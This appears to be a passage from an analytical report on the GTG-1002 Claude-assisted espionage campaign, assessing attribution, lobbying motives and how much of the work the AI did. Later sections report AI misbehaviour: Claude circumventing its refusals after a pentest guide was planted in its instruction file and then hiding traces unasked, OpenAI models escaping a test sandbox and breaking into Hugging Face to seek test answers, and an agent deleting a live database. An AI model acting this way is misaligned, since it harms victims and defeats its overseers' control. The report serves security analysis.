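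These items differ in weight:

- **Infrastructure.** Overlap with earlier groups' servers or networks is potentially the strongest evidence, because it can link the operators to intrusions that others have investigated. Anthropic did not publish the details. Merely hiding a connection to Claude proves little, given how many ordinary Chinese customers do so through resellers.
- **Targets.** The kinds of organisation attacked would interest China's intelligence service, but also other countries' services and some criminals. Since Anthropic has not named the targets, outsiders cannot judge how closely they match.
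- **Working hours.** Several other places share China's time zone, including Taiwan and Singapore. Regular hours suggest an office, which could belong to a ministry or a private contractor.
- **Holidays.** A Chinese holiday narrows the possibilities, but there was little time to observe a pattern. On Anthropic's timeline, the attacks probably lasted no more than about three and a half weeks. Klein mentioned one holiday, whereas Graham wrote of "holidays".

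Together, these pieces of evidence make it likely that a Chinese group was responsible. The case for state involvement is weaker because it depends mainly on the overlaps that Anthropic kept private. The November report refers to a "Chinese state-sponsored group", while Graham's testimony names the Chinese Communist Party as the sponsor. He cited no evidence about the party as distinct from the state.

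China did not accept the attribution. On 14 November Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that he was not familiar with the report, that China opposed hacking, and that it objected to "accusations made without evidence", according to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025). Beijing has repeatedly rejected such accusations and would probably have rejected this one whether or not it was true. But his complaint about missing evidence was a fair criticism of the report itself.

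Doubts about the attribution don't affect the claim about autonomy, because Anthropic could measure what Claude did from its own records without knowing who was directing it. The attribution matters to the argument about motive, because China was central to what Anthropic asked of Congress.

### What Anthropic asked Congress for

Graham made five main requests in his testimony. Each would have helped Anthropic in some way, but they would have had varying effects on open models, which LeCun said were the real target.

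| Request | Possible benefit to Anthropic | Likely effect on open models |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent legal status for CAISI, the government centre that tests AI models | Little new cost, since CAISI already tests Claude; Graham said this speeds up releases | None while testing stays voluntary |
| Light-touch disclosure rules for the largest developers | Competitors would have to publish the kind of information Anthropic already does | Some paperwork for the largest developers; no bar on release |
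| Formal channels for sharing threat information | Earlier warning of attackers | Small, since their developers cannot see most misuse |
| Wider use of AI by defenders | More customers | Possibly more users as well |
| Continued limits on exports of advanced chips to China | Slower Chinese competitors | Harder for Chinese developers to train new ones |

Nothing proposed in the testimony would have banned open models or required a licence to release them, so it does not support LeCun's specific accusation. Disclosure rules can still favour established companies, which can more easily afford to comply. Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind the state's disclosure law, said that the industry "(not Anthropic)" was still pushing for a federal ban on state AI rules. His supporters may take that as a sign of Anthropic's good faith, but a company hoping to shape regulation in its favour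 would also welcome it.

The request on chips comes closest to what LeCun described, because several leading open models are Chinese. Graham also used the incident most directly to support this request. He argued that Anthropic could catch the attackers because they had needed an American model, and that if China could train equally good models, "We simply won't see the attacks coming." Michael Coates, the cybersecurity investor, made much the same argument at the hearing. He went further than Graham on foreign models, proposing that software suppliers disclose which models they use and where those models come from.

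Anthropic published its proposal for disclosure rules in July 2025, two months before it detected GTG-1002. When a congressman later asked Graham in writing about the safety of AI in an age of quantum computing, Graham again recommended testing, threat sharing and chip controls. The company evidently had its requests ready and used the attack to argue for them, which is ordinary lobbying. The lobbying may have influenced which parts of the story Anthropic stressed, but it is not evidence that the company altered its investigators' findings.

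Frightening officials has also proved risky for Anthropic. By June 2026 the US government was blocking foreigners from using the company's Fable and Mythos 5 models. LeCun condemned the restriction and compared it to a ban on the printing press, according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026).

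## How much of the work the AI did

Both sides of the argument about GTG-1002 quote Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, but they often mean different things by "the work". Anthropic itself has given the figure as a share of at least five different totals.

### What the percentage measures

In its November report, Anthropic wrote that the attackers had used Claude to execute 80 to 90 percent of "tactical operations". Its web announcement applied the figure to "the campaign". Logan Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the group had automated that share of "the work that previously required humans to do", while his written statement for the same hearing applied the figure to the campaign's tasks. According to SiliconANGLE's *Mythos remains a mystery as security world faces rising threats* (2026), Jacob Klein in April 2026 applied it to the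 actions taken.

"Tactical" usually refers to carrying out an operation rather than choosing its aims. If Anthropic used the word that way, its figure leaves out choosing the targets and probably building the framework, both of which people did. Claude could then have done 85 percent of the tactical work but much less of the whole campaign.

Graham's spoken version also leaves out the work that scanners and password crackers did for intruders long before AI agents existed. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack consists of 100 tasks, that ordinary programs used to do 40 of them, and that Claude now does 85, including all of those 40. Claude does 85 percent of all the tasks, but it does 45 of the 60 that used to need a person, or 75 percent, which is below Anthropic's range.

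Anthropic based the estimate on "operational tempo, request volumes, and activity patterns", but did not publish the unit it counted or the calculation. Its records can't have included the time an operator spent reading Claude's findings, planning the next attack or repairing the framework, because none of that passed through the model. Anthropic nevertheless put the operators' direct involvement at 10 to 20 percent of "total effort". Other teams apparently took over some of the access afterwards, and their work is presumably missing from the records too.

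The range of 80 to 90 percent is also wider than it sounds. At 80 percent, Claude would have done four hours' worth of work for each hour of human work, and at 90 percent, nine. That difference would affect how many hackers a spy agency needs to hire.

### Four ways to count

Anthropic's report gives timings for two examples, one of breaking in through a flaw and one of emptying a database. These allow a rough check, but the answer depends heavily on what one counts.

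| What is counted | Calculation | Claude's share |
|---|---|---|
| Steps listed in the two examples | 14 of 16, and 9 of 11 | 88 and 82 percent |
| Clock time in the two examples | 1 to 4 hours against 2 to 10 minutes, and 2 to 6 hours against 5 to 20 minutes | 86 to 99 percent |
| Staff replaced | The work of 10 people, under 1 operator | 91 percent |
| Approvals | 4 to 6 per attack, all by people | 0 percent |

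Counting steps comes closest to Anthropic's figure. In each example the operator has two steps, reviewing the findings and approving what comes next, and Claude has all the others. Claude's share over both examples is 23 of 27 steps, or 85 percent, the middle of Anthropic's range. The match doesn't show that Anthropic counted steps. The count also depends on how finely the work is divided. Anthropic listed deploying the exploit and establishing a foothold separately, though a single command could do both.

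The clock-time range pairs the shortest run with the longest review and the longest run with the shortest review. If short runs had short reviews and long runs had long ones, Claude's share was 95 to 97 percent, higher than Anthropic's estimate of 80 to 90 percent. At Anthropic's estimate, four hours of work by Claude would go with roughly 27 to 60 minutes of human work, but in the break-in example the human work took ten minutes at most. Anthropic may have measured something other than time, or the operators may have spent longer than the examples indicate, which would fit Graham's testimony that they had to check everything Claude claimed.

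Clock time is also a flawed measure because the AI's share rises when it works more slowly. If Claude had needed eight hours for the same break-in, its share would have been higher. Counting requests has the same flaw, since an agent that tries many commands that fail makes more requests than one that succeeds at once. The time Claude spent on credentials that didn't work probably raised its share of the activity.

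The staffing estimate avoids this problem because it is based on how many people it would take to produce the same results. If the AI did the work of ten people and one person operated it, its share was ten elevenths, or 91 percent. If Klein's team of "about 10 folks" included its manager, the share was 90 percent. However, Graham offered the 80 to 90 percent figure as an example of what he meant by a ten-person team. The two numbers are probably one judgement expressed twice, so neither confirms the other.

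If the work is measured by approvals, Claude did none of it. If Anthropic's estimate of four to six critical decisions applied to each target, people made at most 120 to 180 such decisions across roughly 30 targets, and probably far fewer, because most of the attacks failed. Each decision took little time but gave a person a chance to stop the attack.

It is harder to judge how much control the operators exercised. Someone who spends two minutes reviewing four hours of work cannot check much of it. Klein told The Wall Street Journal that the hackers attacked "literally with the click of a button" (reprinted in Technology Magazine, 2026). But he also described operators questioning results that looked wrong to them, which people who were only clicking through would not have done.

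The staffing figure is the most useful of the four for estimating how much more a group can do with the same staff by using AI. The approvals matter more for judging whether an attack would have gone ahead without a human operator, and by Anthropic's account it would not have.

### The framework's share

These counts leave out the work people did before the first attack. CyberScoop reported that building the framework, which Klein considered the hardest and most human part of the system, involved scripting, setting up servers and a lot of back-end development. The operators also needed coding skill and planning to connect Claude to its tools.

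Nobody has published how long people spent building the framework, so its effect on Claude's share of the work can only be illustrated with invented figures. Suppose Claude worked for 300 hours during the campaign and the operators for 30. Claude's share of the hours is then 91 percent. If people had also spent 200 hours building the framework, Claude's share would fall to 57 percent. It would fall to half if the building had taken 270 hours.

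The group could use the framework again, though. If it ran ten campaigns of the same size, Claude would have worked 3,000 of the 3,500 hours, or 86 percent. A critic who counts all the building time against one campaign and an analyst who spreads it over ten can therefore reach figures almost 30 points apart from the same facts. SiliconANGLE quoted Klein as saying, "Once it was built, it was fairly easy." Attackers who start from a publicly available framework, as several did in the cases Anthropic reported in September 2026, skip most of the building because someone else has already done it.

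Anthropic did not say in its report whether the builders used an AI model. If Claude wrote much of the framework's code, part of those 200 hours should count as the AI's work. Klein's description makes it unlikely that this was most of the work.

The framework also did some of the work during the attacks, such as tracking their progress and moving them between phases. A figure that divides all the work between Claude and people has no category for ordinary code. A person decides once on a rule such as "when the survey ends, ask Claude to look for flaws", and a program then applies it to every target.

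AI agents were weak at that kind of work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed review by a large group of experts, describes how agents fail during long attacks. They run irrelevant commands, lose track of the state of the operation, and cannot recover from simple errors without human help. GTG-1002's framework dealt with at least the second of these problems, with help from Claude's own notes on each target. Some of Claude's apparent autonomy was therefore the work of programmers who knew where models tend to go wrong.

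Guru and colleagues consider the framework the main thing that set the group apart, and they count it as part of what made the AI autonomous. A sceptic would count it as human engineering, but what the attackers did is the same under either classification.

### What the speed of the requests proves

Anthropic based its strongest claim about autonomy on speed. It wrote that the tempo "proves the use of an autonomous model rather than interactive assistance". It cited thousands of requests at the peak, several per second, and called such rates physically impossible for people.

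The web announcement originally gave a much higher figure, "thousands of requests per second". At that rate, 2,000 requests would take a second or less, compared with about 17 minutes at two requests a second. Technology Magazine was still printing the original figure in January 2026, after Anthropic had corrected it.

Even the corrected rate is too high for a person to have typed each request, so software must have been sending them. This distinguishes GTG-1002 from the criminals who copied text out of a chatbot, but it doesn't establish that Claude was making the decisions.

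An agent sends the model a new request after every command, so thirty instances that each send one every ten seconds produce three requests a second in total. The rate depends mainly on how many instances are running at once, and an unskilled agent would reach it as easily as a skilled one.

A simple script that calls a model could produce the same traffic. For example, a script that asks Claude whether each of 3,000 stolen documents is confidential would make thousands of requests, several per second. Claude would be doing useful analysis, but whoever wrote the script would have decided every step in advance.

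The same example weakens Anthropic's second argument. Claude took in far more data than it wrote out, and Anthropic concluded, probably correctly, that Claude was analysing stolen information rather than writing explanations for a person to read. However, the document-sorting script would also send in long files and get back single words, so the imbalance is evidence of analysis but only weak evidence of who chose the next move.

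To tell an agent that makes decisions from a script that calls one, we would need to know whether each command in the sessions depended on the last result in ways that nobody had written into the code. Anthropic has those sessions, and its descriptions of them are better evidence than the tempo. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote an exploit for the flaw it had found and then surveyed the network behind it. Guru and colleagues credit it with deciding in real time what to do and which data to collect.

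Some items in Anthropic's account are stronger evidence of the AI's contribution than others. Anthropic stressed that Claude independently worked out which stolen credentials opened which systems, but a short script can do this by trying every credential on every system. Picking out proprietary information from a technology company's databases is much harder to script, because the programmer would have to know beforehand what that information looked like.

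Anthropic's evidence that the group was Chinese also suggests that the operation was not highly autonomous. The nine-to-six days, free weekends and holiday break that Klein described to CyberScoop came from usage logs. Nine hours a day for five days is 45 of the week's 168 hours, or 27 percent. If those logs cover Claude's requests as well as the operators' typing, Claude was idle for most of the week, although it could have run day and night.

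The most likely explanation is that the attacks kept reaching points where a person had to respond. If Klein was describing only the hours when people typed, Claude could have been finishing long jobs in the evenings, but that would not explain a holiday without activity. Agents that run unattended leave a different pattern. In one of Anthropic's 2026 cases, agents examined the software of network devices around the clock.

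### Labels for the same event

Anthropic called the campaign a cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale". Graham called it "highly autonomous" in a written statement for a House Committee on Homeland Security hearing, where Representative Brecheen described attacks with "little to no human interaction". The committee had called the operation "partially autonomous" on its website. Klein said it was "not fully automatic or fully agentic", but in June 2026 Guru and two co-authors, including Klein, wrote that the group had used Claude Code as "an autonomous operator". In a summary published the same day, Anthropic said the model had needed human input at "a few key moments".

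The *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeats the figure of 80 to 90 percent for the AI's share of the effort in an intrusion. In the same passage, it states that nobody had reported general-purpose AI systems carrying out "end-to-end cyberattacks in the real world".

Yet Klein had used that phrase about the GTG-2002 extortion campaign in August 2025. Three months later, Anthropic said people had remained "very much in the loop" in that campaign. By then Anthropic had a more autonomous case to compare it with, though the facts of GTG-2002 had not changed.

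### Scales of autonomy

Published scales are more useful than loose adjectives because their authors have to define each level. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, proposed one for hacking tools, modelled on the car industry's levels of driving automation. He distinguished automation, in which a system follows steps that somebody has set, from autonomy, in which it adapts to situations its designers did not foresee. His six levels are:

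- **Level 0.** The person uses no tools, which he considers practically impossible.
- **Level 1.** Tools such as Metasploit carry out commands, and the person makes every decision.
- **Level 2.** A language model suggests plans and writes code, and the person carries them out.
- **Level 3.** The system completes whole attack sequences in well-defined settings. People handle unusual cases and check the results.
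- **Level 4.** The system aims to handle an entire security assessment, including fixes, with as little human intervention as possible.
- **Level 5.** The system needs nobody, under any conditions. No such system existed when he wrote.

He added that a system that can't continue until a user clicks is at Level 3 at most. GTG-1002's framework needed approval before breaking in, so it belongs at Level 3, which he also calls semi-autonomous.

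The scale has two weaknesses when applied to attackers. Level 4 also requires the ability to fix flaws, which a spy has no reason to want, so an attack could hardly reach it. Mayoral-Vilches also works for Alias Robotics, and his example of Level 4 is the company's own system, CAI. A person supervises CAI too, though the supervision is apparently optional.

Even so, his team has judged its own system fairly strictly. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) describes CAI's entry in a 48-hour contest on industrial control system security in October 2025. CAI solved 32 of the 34 challenges and came sixth among more than 1,000 teams, although the researchers stopped it halfway through. They called its work automated but "not fully autonomous", because people had to fetch the challenges, submit the answers and supply small hints. In the first hour, when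 the challenges were short, these manual steps slowed CAI down noticeably. Similarly, the few minutes that GTG-1002's operators spent on each approval were a small share of the total time only because Claude's jobs took hours.

Even these researchers are inconsistent. In one caption in the same paper, they describe CAI's assessment of a heat pump as both "semi-autonomous" and proceeding "without human intervention".

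Other scales put GTG-1002 in slightly different places because they measure different things. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses five levels named after the user's role, from an operator who directs every action to an observer who can only watch. At the third level, the agent leads but consults the user for expertise. The people running GTG-1002 could do more than watch, but they mostly approved or refused actions, which puts them at the fourth level.

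*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces an older five-level scale by Morris and colleagues, whose levels are named after the AI's role. Claude also fits the fourth level of this scale, "expert", at which the AI drives the work and a person gives guidance. The word "consultant" refers to the AI in this scale but to the human in the other.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) distinguishes between a person who approves each action and one who sets limits in advance and then supervises. GTG-1002's operators did both, approving the break-in and then letting Claude explore the network for hours. Assigning a single level of autonomy to the whole campaign hides that difference.

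*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) sorts 487 published incidents and demonstrations under four labels: assistant, approval-gated, semi-autonomous and fully autonomous. The label depends on the most independent action in the event, regardless of what the product's makers advertise. The paper's example of a semi-autonomous system is a coding agent that reportedly deleted a company's live database in July 2025. The agent ran several damaging commands without approval for each, but it was doing a job a user had given it. Claude's work between approvals fits the same description.

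The table applies the rules of two of these scales to the main 2025 cases. The placements are judgements based on the publishers' reports, some of which give little detail.

| Case | What the AI decided | Approval while it ran | Mayoral-Vilches | Kumar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT accounts, GTG-5004, Vietnam campaign | How to write code, what to advise | People took the steps themselves | Level 2 | Assistant |
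| UTA0388 | Wording of emails, perhaps more | Some drafts edited; the rest unknown | Level 2 or higher | Unclear |
| LAMEHUG | Which Windows commands met a fixed request | None | Automated; fits no level well | Semi-autonomous or higher |
| PromptLock | Which files to attack, and how | None | Level 3 | Semi-autonomous or higher |
| GTG-2002 | Which data to take, how much to demand | Apparently switched off for single commands | Level 2 or 3 | Semi-autonomous |
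| GTG-1002 | Most steps between approvals | Four to six decisions per attack | Level 3 | Semi-autonomous |

LAMEHUG ran without human approval, so in that respect it was more autonomous than GTG-1002, but its model had almost nothing to decide. A system can act without permission and still make few decisions, so a single scale of autonomy has to favour one measure over the other. GTG-1002 is remarkable for how many decisions were left to the AI, though the extent to which it acted without permission is rather ordinary.

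A higher level of autonomy also doesn't reliably mean greater danger. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, Kumar and colleagues found real harm in 8 percent of those involving assistants and 54 percent of those involving fully autonomous systems. Much of that gap reflects how the events became public. Flaws that researchers disclosed and demonstrations they staged seldom have victims, and these made up 76 of the 83 assistant records but only 26 of the 59 fully autonomous ones.

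When the researchers adjusted for this across the full catalogue, the shares were 42, 41, 34 and 45 percent, from the least to the most autonomous label. They warn that their catalogue can't measure risk, and their employer sells security products for agents. Still, the adjusted figures fit Anthropic's finding in September 2026 that people had directed every step in several of the most damaging operations it saw.

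### Disagreements about facts and about words

Many of the arguments over GTG-1002's autonomy would continue even if everyone agreed about what happened. Someone who accepts every detail of Anthropic's account can call the campaign partially autonomous, semi-autonomous or highly autonomous, depending on whether they give more weight to human approvals or to hours worked. Whether it was an "end-to-end" AI attack likewise depends on whether an attack can count as end-to-end when people approve some of the steps.

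The "no" in Brecheen's "little to no human interaction" is false by Anthropic's own account, because people chose the targets, built the framework and made several decisions in each attack. "Little" is defensible for the hours they spent while Claude was working.

The factual disagreements are about things someone could, in principle, look up. Dan Tentler doubted that Claude would do such work so willingly and well, and Claude's sessions would show whether it had. The sessions would also show how often the code around Claude chose the next step. Only the attackers would know how many hours people spent on the framework and on checking results, if they kept count. Anthropic can only estimate those hours.

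The time needed to build the attack framework is the missing number that would change the practical conclusions most. If several skilled engineers needed months, only groups that already had such people could have carried out this kind of attack in September 2025, and Claude's 80 to 90 percent share of the work depended on a human contribution that few others could make. If one competent programmer needed two weeks, thousands of people could have done the same. Public frameworks have since made the building time less important for new attackers, but it still determines how much the 2025 campaign revealed about what Claude could do for someone less capable than a state's own hackers.

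## What outsiders could check, then and since

Outsiders could answer most of the factual questions about Claude's share of the work if they had its session records, but Anthropic has not published them. Readers of the November 2025 report also could not check simpler claims, including the claim that the break-ins happened.

### What the report left out

An offensive security specialist who writes as djnn said in a post, quoted at length by The Stack, that threat reports typically include indicators of compromise, name the attackers' tools, match the attackers' behaviour to ATT&CK, and give the dates and sending addresses of phishing emails.

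Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, cited a recent case in which CISA and its counterparts in other countries had published detailed indicators from a continuing Chinese espionage campaign, so other organisations could work out whether the same group had attacked them. Outsiders can also use such indicators to check the publisher's account. If a company finds one of the listed addresses in its own logs from the right week, it has evidence of the campaign that the publisher did not supply.

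Anthropic published no indicators of compromise for GTG-1002. The Stack noted that the company described the attackers' tools by type, such as network scanners and password crackers, without naming any. Anthropic also left out the victims' names, the prompts and the logs. djnn complained that readers could not learn what the group had taken or who was at risk. The complaint is a little unfair, since Anthropic did list the industries and the kinds of data involved. But a chemical company reading the report could not tell whether it was a target unless Anthropic had contacted it.

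BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) said that Anthropic had also not answered its requests for technical information about the attacks. It quoted a post by Kevin Beaumont, who took the missing indicators as a sign that Anthropic did not "want to be called out". Beaumont had no evidence of that motive. In the same post he predicted that existing detections would probably catch open-source tools, so by his own account defenders lost little protection without the indicators, though they did lose a way to check whether Anthropic had exaggerated.

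Some critics wanted evidence of Claude's part in the attacks. Dan Tentler asked to see logs, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. Jen Easterly asked which tasks AI had accelerated and how often people stepped in, which a list of internet addresses would not have shown.

### What each missing item would have established

| Missing item | What it could have shown | What it would have left open |
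|---|---|---|
| Internet addresses and domain names | Whether the group had contacted a given network, and perhaps a link to earlier Chinese groups | Whether a person or Claude sent the commands |
| Names of the tools | Which existing detections should have worked | Whether Claude used the tools well |
| Names of the victims | Who could confirm the break-ins and judge the losses | How much of the work the AI did |
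| Prompts and logs | Who chose each step, and how often Claude failed or refused | Who the operators were, and whether every reported theft was real |

Leaving out the victims' names is the easiest omission to excuse, because security firms commonly keep them confidential too. Even if named, a victim could have confirmed only the break-in, not the AI's part in it.

The prompts and logs would have been the most informative evidence, but only if outsiders could read all of them. A publisher that selects ten sessions out of thousands can make a model look much more or less independent than it was.

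Anthropic has since filled one small gap by naming Kali Linux, the collection from which the attackers probably took many of their tools.

### Whether Anthropic should have published the indicators

Jacob Klein and Logan Graham, replying for the company, said it had shared the indicators privately with partners, including other leading AI developers.

Private sharing let other developers search for the same group among their own users, which matters because people banned by one company can open an account with another. It did not help organisations that were left out of the sharing. Anthropic could see only what the group did through Claude, so it could not have warned companies the group attacked by hand or with another model. The group also appears to have passed its access to other teams, who may have stayed in the networks after Anthropic closed the accounts. Public indicators would have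 been most useful to these two sets of victims.

The case for not publishing indicators is stronger for file fingerprints than for internet addresses. A commenter, KC, writing under Schneier (2025), *AI as Cyberattacker*, asked whether defenders needed indicators when the attackers had relied on open-source tools. The fingerprint of a free scanner would match copies on penetration testers' laptops everywhere. But the group ran its commands from dedicated machines, and those machines, or whatever relayed their traffic, must have connected to the victims from some address. Anthropic has not revealed whether it knew the addresses.

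Publishing also shows attackers what the investigators have found. But Anthropic had banned the accounts by November, so the group already knew it had been caught. Secrecy may still have protected a government inquiry or a source, and Klein said he had evidence he could not disclose.

Indicators also expire. Blocking last month's malware fingerprint may be useless against a group like GTG-20006, whose agents rebuilt malware as soon as security products recognised it. But a company checking whether it was attacked in September 2025 is searching old logs, where an address the attackers have since abandoned is as useful as a current one.

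The case for secrecy is much stronger for prompts and logs. Publishing the prompts that got Claude to treat the intrusions as defensive testing would have given other attackers instructions, and the logs presumably contain victims' passwords and plans of their networks.

Anthropic's later practice undermines its position on addresses. In September 2026 it published indicators for five of the six hacking groups it profiled, including the addresses some of them connected from, their domain names and the Telegram groups they used. One of the five was GTG-20006, a suspected state espionage operation, so the company evidently does not think state involvement rules out publication. The sixth group, for which it gave no indicators, was GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates. Anthropic published none for GTG-1002 either.

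### Repetition of Anthropic's account

No victim, government agency or security firm appears to have publicly confirmed GTG-1002 from its own evidence. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) noted that only Anthropic had detected the activity, by monitoring its own service, and attributed the dispute over the campaign to the missing indicators. The members of Congress who described the attacks relied on what Anthropic had told them.

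MITRE ATT&CK has nevertheless given the campaign an official-looking identifier, C0062. It lists 26 techniques and variants, citing the same reference for all of them, and its descriptions closely follow Anthropic's November report, down to the types of database and server. Guru and colleagues, who had Anthropic's internal records, counted 30 techniques. The two teams may have counted differently, but one would expect analysts who had only the published text to list slightly fewer.

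MITRE's entry also goes further than Anthropic's account in places. MITRE filed the group's testing machines under the technique for hijacking other people's servers, although Anthropic wrote only that the machines were dedicated to testing. MITRE also wrote that the stolen data left "over Claude", whereas in Anthropic's example Claude downloaded it to a local system. Readers who treat the entry as a second source could mistake these interpretations for new facts. MITRE was more cautious about attribution, describing "a likely China nexus" actor where Anthropic had expressed high confidence in state sponsorship.

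Researchers have also repeated the story, which makes it more familiar but adds no evidence. *BlueSTAR* (Boboila, Cadet and colleagues, 2026), a paper on automated defence, describes the campaign as "documented" by Anthropic and concludes that it did not require a skilled human operator. That conclusion ignores what Klein, of Anthropic, had said about the work of building the framework.

Microsoft's findings about hotel Wi-Fi attacks are independent, but they concern a different group, GTG-20006. They are a reason to think Anthropic's investigators can identify a real espionage campaign from Claude's records. They are not evidence of how many organisations GTG-1002 entered, or of whether Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Anthropic now calls GTG-1002 a "suspected" state-sponsored campaign, but it is probably not weakening its earlier claim, since it describes other state groups in the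 same report that way.

### Logs recovered from attackers

The 2026 cases offer better evidence about what AI agents do in real intrusions, because outsiders obtained records that the model's developer had not selected. In the most detailed early case, one operator broke into nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, according to Check Point Research. Researchers then recovered files from servers the attacker had rented, and Gambit Security published the findings in February.

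According to counts in the files, the operator entered 1,088 prompts, and Claude Code executed 5,317 commands in response over 34 sessions. Nobody has published such counts for GTG-1002.

Each prompt led to about five commands, and an average session contained 32 prompts. If every prompt counts as one human action and every command as one AI action, Claude took 83 percent of the actions, which is within the 80 to 90 percent range Anthropic gave for GTG-1002. But the person was directing the work every few commands, much more closely than Anthropic says GTG-1002's operators did. A share in that range is therefore compatible with different amounts of human control, and only a record of the sessions can show how much there was.

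Outsiders could also see how the attacker got past Claude's safeguards. At first Claude recognised the requests as hacking and refused them. The attacker then pasted a long penetration-testing guide into Claude Code's file of standing instructions, and Claude complied in later sessions. In some of them, Claude extracted a server's password file and altered timestamps to hide traces without being specifically asked to. This answers part of Tentler's question about why attackers get help that honest users don't, though this case began three months after GTG-1002 and possibly involved a newer model.

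The attacker also had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 automatically analyse data from the compromised servers, and used the results to set tasks for new Claude sessions. Anthropic's own records would have shown only Claude's part of the work, so any percentage Anthropic calculated from them would have left out the rest.

Several parties have corroborated parts of the account. Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems* reported that Anthropic had investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts involved. In April 2026, Oasis Security's *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* described the firm's own analysis of AI logs and stolen data from the attacker's infrastructure. If Oasis and Gambit worked from the same files, their agreement is better evidence that they interpreted the files correctly than that the files are authentic.

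A third firm, Dragos, which specialises in industrial systems, reportedly examined an attack on a water utility in the same campaign. According to an online reference page, *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)*, Dragos found that Claude had independently identified the utility's control systems as important and looked for a way to reach them. If this second-hand account is accurate, it is a real example of an AI choosing a target inside a network.

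The logs did not end the dispute. Gambit reported the theft of nearly 195 million taxpayer records, but SC Media wrote that Mexico's tax authority and its national electoral institute had dismissed the reported breach. Gambit had a reason to want attention, since it had announced $61 million in funding a week before the story appeared, and the officials had an obvious reason to deny a breach. Logs from the attacker's side are good evidence of which commands Claude ran, but the agencies' denials concern what those commands obtained. To settle that, someone would have to compare the recovered data with the agencies' own records.

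Recovered evidence can also make the AI's role look smaller. In April 2026 researchers described Bissa Scanner, a criminal operation whose server they had found exposed on the internet. Check Point Research counted more than 900 confirmed compromises and dated the operation's start to September 2025, the month Anthropic detected GTG-1002. The operator used Claude Code to understand and repair the scanner's code and to decide which victims were worth pursuing, but the scanner itself carried out the break-ins. Readers who saw only a headline about Claude and 900 victims might well have imagined something closer to GTG-1002.

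### One intrusion seen from both ends

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, published an account of a break-in to its own systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an autonomous agent system that entered through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and moved between internal clusters of machines over a weekend. This time the account came from the victim, whose logs held more than 17,000 events.

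Hugging Face used AI agents to go through the log, reconstruct the timeline, extract indicators of compromise and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days. Safeguards on commercial models had blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator submitting attack commands from an attacker, so the company ran GLM-5.2, a downloadable Chinese model, on its own machines. It also reported the break-in to law enforcement and brought in outside forensic specialists.

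According to Fortune (2026), a later report from the company showed that most of the agent's roughly 17,600 actions had failed. Easterly had wanted this kind of figure for GTG-1002, but Anthropic gave no such count for Claude's actions. An employee who helped write the report noted that whenever the agent called a destructive cloud function, it requested only a simulation. Outsiders can learn this much about an intruder's behaviour when the victim keeps a complete log.

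Hugging Face could not tell which model had attacked it, but suggested it was either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open one. Five days later OpenAI announced that the intruders were its own models, which had escaped from an isolated test of their hacking abilities and attacked Hugging Face because they had inferred that it might hold the test answers.

In its technical report, OpenAI said the compromise took place from 11 to 13 July and that it discovered suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after the victim went public. In the GTG-1002 case, the developer noticed first, and the victims have never spoken publicly.

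The SANS Internet Storm Center, which publishes security news and analysis, pointed out in *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* that disclosures like OpenAI's double as advertising for a model's abilities, and advised readers to treat this one as marketing until someone corroborated it. Critics had raised the same objection against Anthropic. In OpenAI's case, however, the victim had published its account before OpenAI connected the two events, and had already concluded from its own logs that an autonomous agent was responsible. OpenAI then hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, and worked with METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organisations, on an outside assessment of the models' behaviour.

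Together, the two accounts show that AI agents have broken into a real company's production systems without a person directing the attack, which the November 2025 report could not establish. The victim's log documents the break-in, and the developer's records show that no human operator was behind it. The circumstances were unusual because OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards and was testing a research model it did not intend to release. By contrast, a spy with a commercial account in September 2025 had a weaker model and had to word prompts so that it would comply.

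The Hugging Face case also qualifies a warning from Check Point Research, which had written in May that AI-executed commands look enough like skilled human work to escape victims' defences. All the operations in its report were discovered through attackers' carelessness or monitoring by AI companies. Hugging Face, by contrast, caught its intruder with its own AI-assisted monitoring, though it was unusually well equipped and the intruder was far from stealthy.

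Detailed disclosure helped other defenders too. Elastic, a security software company, matched each stage of the Hugging Face attack to detection rules that its customers could switch on. It found that its existing rules covered those kinds of behaviour, which fits Beaumont's view of GTG-1002's methods. Matching rules to an attack afterwards is easier than stopping one in progress, but the November 2025 report didn't include enough detail for anyone to do even that.

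Anthropic could still arrange for outsiders to check GTG-1002, much as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in. Reviewers bound by confidentiality could read the sessions, count the prompts, commands and failures, and publish only the totals, without identifying victims or teaching attackers the cover stories. The delay would not affect the count if Anthropic has kept the records.

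## Whether real incidents persuaded people whom laboratory tests had not

AI models were already doing well on hacking tests when Anthropic published its account of GTG-1002, but many security specialists had found the tests unimpressive. An attack on real organisations ought to be harder to dismiss, and what specialists and officials wrote and did over the following year gives some indication of whether it was.

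### What the tests showed by late 2025

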